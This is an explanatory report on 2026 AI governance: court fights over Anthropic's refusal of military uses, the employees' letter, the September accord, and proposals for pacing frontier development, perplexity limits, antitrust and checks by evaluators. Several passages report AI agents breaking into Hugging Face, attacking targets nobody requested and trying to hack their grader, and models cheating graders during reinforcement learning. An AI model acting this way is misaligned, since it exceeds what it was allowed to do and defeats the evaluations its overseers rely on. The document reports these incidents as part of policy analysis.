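The San Francisco court focused on motive. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. The department kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and the government later discussed using the company's newest model in sensitive work. The court thought this conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

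The Washington court gave more weight to the military's needs. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. In September the majority found that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems was the kind of security risk the law covers. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

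The rulings concern different statutes, so they do not formally contradict each other, but it is awkward for the government that one court found retaliation where another found a well-supported security judgement. A company can legally refuse a military use, but the government may have a lawful way to make the refusal expensive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the September ruling widens the conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain where they stand.

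### Why one refusal held

Hegseth's order applied to the department's AI contracts generally, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all relaxed their own limits on military work. One company's refusal therefore limits the use of its own models but probably has much less effect on what the military does.

This makes Anthropic's conduct in February puzzling. On the same day that Hegseth issued his ultimatum, the company's new policy took effect without the old promise to pause. Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise was that less careful rivals would carry on regardless. The same reasoning applies to military work, since another supplier could take the contract, yet Anthropic kept its commitment there at the risk of losing a major customer.

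The difference may lie in what each promise was for. The pause was meant to reduce the total danger from AI, which one company can't do much about if its rivals continue. The refusal was meant to limit what Anthropic itself would take part in, and it does that whatever its rivals do. If this explanation is right, companies under competitive pressure should be more likely to keep promises not to take part in something than promises whose benefit depends on everyone's restraint. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had more to lose from pausing. Losing the Pentagon's business was painful, but a long pause could have made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier.

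The refusal was also simpler to keep, because Anthropic only had to leave two clauses in a contract. To keep its promise, OpenAI had to rebuild its research systems while its competitors went on working, and then decide for itself whether it had done enough. Outsiders could not see most of that work. A company in OpenAI's position can comply with the wording of its rule by taking "halt further development" to mean halting only what does not yet comply, and outsiders may never learn how much work that interpretation exempted.

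Anthropic could have reinterpreted its prohibitions too. "Lethal autonomous warfare" leaves room for argument about how much human involvement is enough, so the company could have accepted the Pentagon's wording to keep the contract and declared its principles intact. It had already loosened its terms once, which suggests that the remaining prohibitions were the ones its leaders cared about most. Anthropic's refusal to drop them is therefore weak evidence about how it would treat a commitment that mattered less to its leaders.

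The two episodes will probably also change what the next company expects. OpenAI slowed down for a few weeks and then released its most capable model, which makes a short delay seem manageable. Anthropic kept its word and spent most of the year in court against the US government, although four days after losing in Washington it joined President Trump in signing the September 2026 accord. Other developers could reasonably conclude that the US government tolerates promises to be careful more readily than promises to refuse.

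## Attempts at joint commitments between rivals in 2026

OpenAI paused part of its work in August 2026, but its rivals carried on. A joint commitment is meant to prevent this by having several companies accept the same restraint at the same time, with the condition that each must keep to it only while the others do.

A joint promise to slow down lowers each company's risk of falling behind, but the temptation to cheat remains. Unlike a lone promise, it therefore requires the companies to define "slower" in the same way, start together, and have some means of finding out whether the others are complying. Every serious competitor must also join, since one strong company that stays out can leave the whole group at the same disadvantage as a company that slows down alone.

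These requirements matter less if companies prefer to be cautious whenever their rivals are. A believable public announcement might then be enough, and there were several in the second half of 2026.

### The employees' letter

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The two positions are consistent, since Anthropic's main objection to pausing had been that less careful rivals would not pause too.

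The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and staff at OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller developers such as Thinking Machines. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total passed 1,200 within a day.

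The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argues that this work has to start early, because companies and governments that wait too long will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. He also quotes OpenAI's response, in which the company expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before, so that point may have been closer than OpenAI's wording suggested.

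The letter was a weak commitment, because employees can't bind their employers and asking for tools requires no sacrifice from a company. It was more useful as information, because an executive who doubted that anyone else would ever slow down could now see senior people at several competitors saying publicly that they might have to. Elon Musk was the obvious exception. He had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

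### A standards body

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body as a more permanent arrangement, and the companies held talks on one. Such a body could provide the shared definitions a joint promise needs. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own danger thresholds, so two developers can both comply while taking very different risks. With a shared standard, an auditor could apply the same test to both.

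The companies would still need a reason to follow the standard. The industry's existing safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, has no power over its members, whereas the nuclear operators' institute, INPO, had the backing of a government regulator. The companies would also have difficulty with voting rules. If every member had a veto, the least careful company would in effect set the standard, but that company might leave if a majority could overrule it.

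### Nine hours on 12 September

Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed slower development. According to Berkowitz, Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

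In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

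He also answered the old objection that researchers would not know how to use the extra time a slowdown gave them. He had agreed with it in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack. Studying them for those dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, and he believed that another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

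His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

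The steps do not have to happen in order, but the second depends heavily on the first. A company is unlikely to accept a limit on its own progress if it cannot tell whether its rivals are respecting theirs.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed slowing down but did not commit their companies to any particular pace. Berkowitz wrote the next day that it was unclear whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant. Outsiders also had reason to be suspicious of the timing, because the midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were pressing to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

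David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, replied the same night by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

This is a reasonable test of sincerity, because a company can always slow its own work. But Sacks did not address why the companies wanted a joint arrangement. A company that slowed down alone would bear the whole burden and might change very little. If two companies agreed to slow down together, they might break competition law. Both companies later partly met his challenge. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. However, a company that pauses releases can still use its models for research, which was the use that worried Amodei most.

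### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September Trump hosted the companies' leaders at the White House, and six companies signed a one-page document with him. It is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #83*) explain that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general, so his title does not imply that the promises apply only to a future system.

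The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia is unusual in the group because it is mainly a chipmaker. Amazon and Microsoft, which both published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, did not sign, and neither did any developer outside the United States.

The document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It set no dates, but the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December, when they met the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. The table combines the four layers with the deadlines, which come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

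| Layer | What each company promised | What it agreed to do by when |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking into systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Give oversight staff enough power to see that the controls work | Form the team by 31 December |
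| Outside evaluators | Let independent assessors examine the controls | Hire an external auditor by 31 December |
| Independent board oversight | Have a board committee review reports on the controls | "Aim to" hold a committee meeting by 31 January |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused them. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. That agency enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, so it is best placed to act if a company publicly and falsely claims to be keeping a promise.

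The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", and the signatories accepted that codifying their steps might make sense. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. Duball is more sceptical, calling it a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. He also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought technological change had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete.

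None of the four layers requires a company to slow down, although four of the signatories' leaders had endorsed doing so less than three weeks before the accord. The layers also don't make one company's duties depend on what another does. If Meta failed to hire an auditor, the other five would still have to hire theirs, and Meta would face no penalty. In this respect the accord is six identical but separate promises. It could still prepare for a real joint commitment, because the companies could check one another more easily later if they all had auditors. But none of the December deadlines requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or share them with its rivals.

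### Reactions and first steps

Sacks treated the accord as a success and credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that developers were "moving together as one". Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both described it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord in many ways a positive step that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

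Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the approach itself. Duball quotes him as saying that only liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the harm. The accord's text offers little answer to his point about the race, since its promises do not address how fast the companies compete.

Professional auditors were worried about the third layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. A second auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), wants rules for the profession, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both work in an industry that would gain from such rules, and Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance. Their argument is still a good one, because the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and without a minimum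 standard it can shop for a lenient auditor.

The second layer has a different weakness, which is that executives can ignore the warnings they receive. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed security concerns from their own staff months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already employed people who noticed the danger, so adding another team of them would not have made the company much safer unless executives had to listen.

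By early December the deadlines were the main action under the accord. Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work. The board meeting is only something to "aim" for, not a commitment. Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor for such new work, so companies may turn to firms they already know. Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators inside before the deadlines existed, and it is unclear whether those arrangements will count. Even so, the dates make the promises much easier to check, because in January anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor.

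### Amodei's proposal for a law

In November Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

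As a hypothetical example of the wait's effect, suppose a company takes 120 days to build one model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. Four models then take 120 + 60 + 30 + 15 = 225 days. If the company has to wait 75 days after each of the first three before using it, the four take 450 days. The effect grows as AI gets faster. Even if building a model took no time, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only about four to six new models a year. Evaluators and security staff would have at least that waiting period to examine each model.

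The rule would depend on what counts as "much stronger". A company could release a series of small improvements to its own researchers, each too minor to trigger the wait. It could also keep using the old model during the wait, so the delay would be somewhat shorter in practice than in the example.

Unlike a joint promise, a law would cover companies that did not want to sign, and nobody would have to trust a rival's good faith. Amodei listed steps that Anthropic had already taken towards the five principles without waiting for Congress, and argued that good practice spreads because other companies copy whatever attracts talented recruits. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers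 even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

### OpenAI's proposal for a limit

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a report in The Next Web, they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

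A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the words that actually followed. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Suppose a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing between four equally likely words. Stronger models generally score lower, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Models actually predict fragments of words, and developers divide words differently, so a fair comparison has to adjust for the length of the text.

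Perplexity has several advantages as the basis of an agreement. It is a single number that takes little computation to calculate, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as an exam that models can pass. It also tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, so a company can estimate before a training run whether the result will cross a limit. But no perplexity score obviously corresponds to human-level ability. Language models have predicted text better than people for years, including models that could do very little else, so the companies could not set the limit at the human score.

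Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections. Kaplan knows the measure well, having led research in 2020 that showed how predictably language models get better at predicting text as they grow.

He first objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. A model learns to predict text in its first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to plan, use tools and work on a task for hours, and it can improve greatly at these without predicting ordinary text any better. Two models with the same perplexity might therefore differ widely in how well they can hack a network.

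He also argues that the measure is easy to game. In most tests a company wants its model to look strong, but under a limit it would want the model to look weak. It could, for instance, omit from the training data kinds of writing that appear in the test but have little commercial value. The model would then predict the test passages badly but program just as well.

The third objection, that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, follows from the first. If an agreement restricts one source of progress, companies will put their effort into the other. That could make matters worse, because models learn to cheat their graders during reinforcement learning.

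These objections are strong against using perplexity as the only measure, but weaker against using it as one of several. Kaplan's decision to publish his company's figures suggests that he sees some value in perplexity. The exchange was also unusual because two fierce rivals were discussing in public how to measure a limit on both of them.

### Competition law

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The obvious legal obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts almost automatically treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal. They judge other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies that break the law can face criminal fines, and anyone they harm can sue for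 three times the damage.

A joint promise by AI developers to delay their models looks a lot like a restriction of output. The developers could argue that the delay makes the public safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A society of professional engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors could not justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

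In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. The case shows why agreements between competitors to innovate more slowly raise legal suspicion. But the carmakers had allegedly held back a safety improvement, and a court might well take a different view of AI developers holding back a danger.

The accord is much safer legally than a joint slowdown, because hiring an auditor doesn't reduce what a company can sell. Agreeing on technical standards is usually acceptable too, provided that the members don't use them to exclude a rival. So the agreements that are easiest to defend legally do the least to restrain the race. The capability limits that Altman and Brockman suggest would be among the hardest to defend legally if the companies simply agreed on them.

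Trump's signature would not necessarily protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not excuse the oil companies involved. Congress could pass an exemption for safety agreements. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved, and the government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But Congress wrote that provision to increase supply, so using it to slow an industry down would stretch its purpose.

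A simpler option is for the government to impose the restraint. If a statute requires every developer to wait 60 days, the companies have made no agreement with each other. They may also lobby together for such a statute, because the courts protect joint petitions to government. The July letter and Amodei's outline of legislation are therefore legally safe, but both depend on Congress, which had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-November.

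### Checking that rivals comply

Amodei proposes using embedded evaluators to verify commitments. He compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. The comparison makes the evaluators seem more powerful than they are, because bank supervisors have legal powers, while evaluators work inside AI companies only with the companies' permission. Still, an evaluator who is on site every week should notice a breach much sooner than an annual auditor would, and quick detection makes cooperation stable in a repeated game.

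*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes a lack of trust in the likely evaluators. Many safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, accept free use of those companies' models, and take money from funders concerned with existential risk. Sceptics say that METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors. METR has since published findings that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration of Anthropic's research, which is some evidence of METR's independence. Rivals might still worry about letting an evaluator with ties to Anthropic learn their secrets, even if it is strict with Anthropic in public.

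Developers could reduce this problem by paying into a common fund and letting a public body assign the evaluators. They could also use several evaluators at once, as OpenAI has done. Olson reports that some well-connected people in Washington were thinking of starting their own evaluation firms. These firms would help only if they were competent, and Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

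Some promises are harder to check than others. To verify a 60-day wait, an evaluator mainly needs records of when researchers first used a model. A perplexity limit is also easy to check if the evaluator can run the model on passages that the developer has never seen. Judging whether safeguards are adequate is much harder, and evaluators often can't do it with current tests. Rivals may therefore find it easiest to agree on crude limits, but Kaplan's objections show that these are also the easiest to get around.

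### Developers in China

A slowdown among American companies would not bind their Chinese competitors. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepts this constraint and thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

If American developers slow down alone, the size of their lead over Chinese developers limits how much extra time they can gain for safety research. Suppose they are eight months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead then shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after sixteen months. In that time the Americans make eight months' progress, so they gain eight months for safety research. A gentler slowdown would spread the same eight months over a longer period. The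 Americans could gain more time if Chinese developers depend partly on learning from American models, since Chinese progress would then slow too.

Amodei's main reply is to protect the lead. He supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, and Mowshowitz lists three bills before Congress that he wants passed. Tighter controls would provide more time but might also make China less willing to negotiate the agreement in Amodei's third step. The White House has made some progress on that step by starting to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Neither country could use the hotline to verify that the other has slowed down.

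Open models raise a further difficulty. Most of the best models that anyone can download come from Chinese start-ups, Olson writes, and some American businesses use them to save money and avoid depending on the frontier developers. If a slowdown made American models less competitive, more customers would switch to them. The government could restrict the Chinese models, but Olson warns that this might provoke a revolt among American businesses.

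### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown negotiated by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that his proposals would benefit Anthropic's business. Olson notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion while warning that its product might destroy humanity.

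Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the companies for nearly the opposite reason from Sacks. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and thinks regulation can change those incentives. But Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for pacing, and Karpf does not want an industry to police itself or one executive to have so much influence over how it is governed. On his view, the answer to regulatory capture is stronger public regulation, whereas Sacks mostly uses the accusation of capture to argue for less.

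A rule can be good for both Anthropic and everyone else, so asking whom each rule would burden is more useful than asking about motives. Requiring developers to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one would mainly burden the leaders, since a company that is catching up has no such model. But embedded evaluators cost roughly the same at a small company as at a large one, so a law requiring them everywhere would favour large companies. A revenue threshold like the one in California's SB 53 would avoid most of that harm.

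Amodei's other positions also count somewhat against the charge. He wants states to be free to set stricter rules than any federal law, and says that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking comfortable rules for itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. He could still benefit from the parts of a law that burden his competitors, and Anthropic would have the most influence over the details after Congress had stopped paying attention.

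The accord could also be accused of regulatory capture, because six of the industry's most powerful companies are setting their own minimum standards and hiring their own auditors. Sacks welcomed it, although he sees regulatory capture in proposals for a law.
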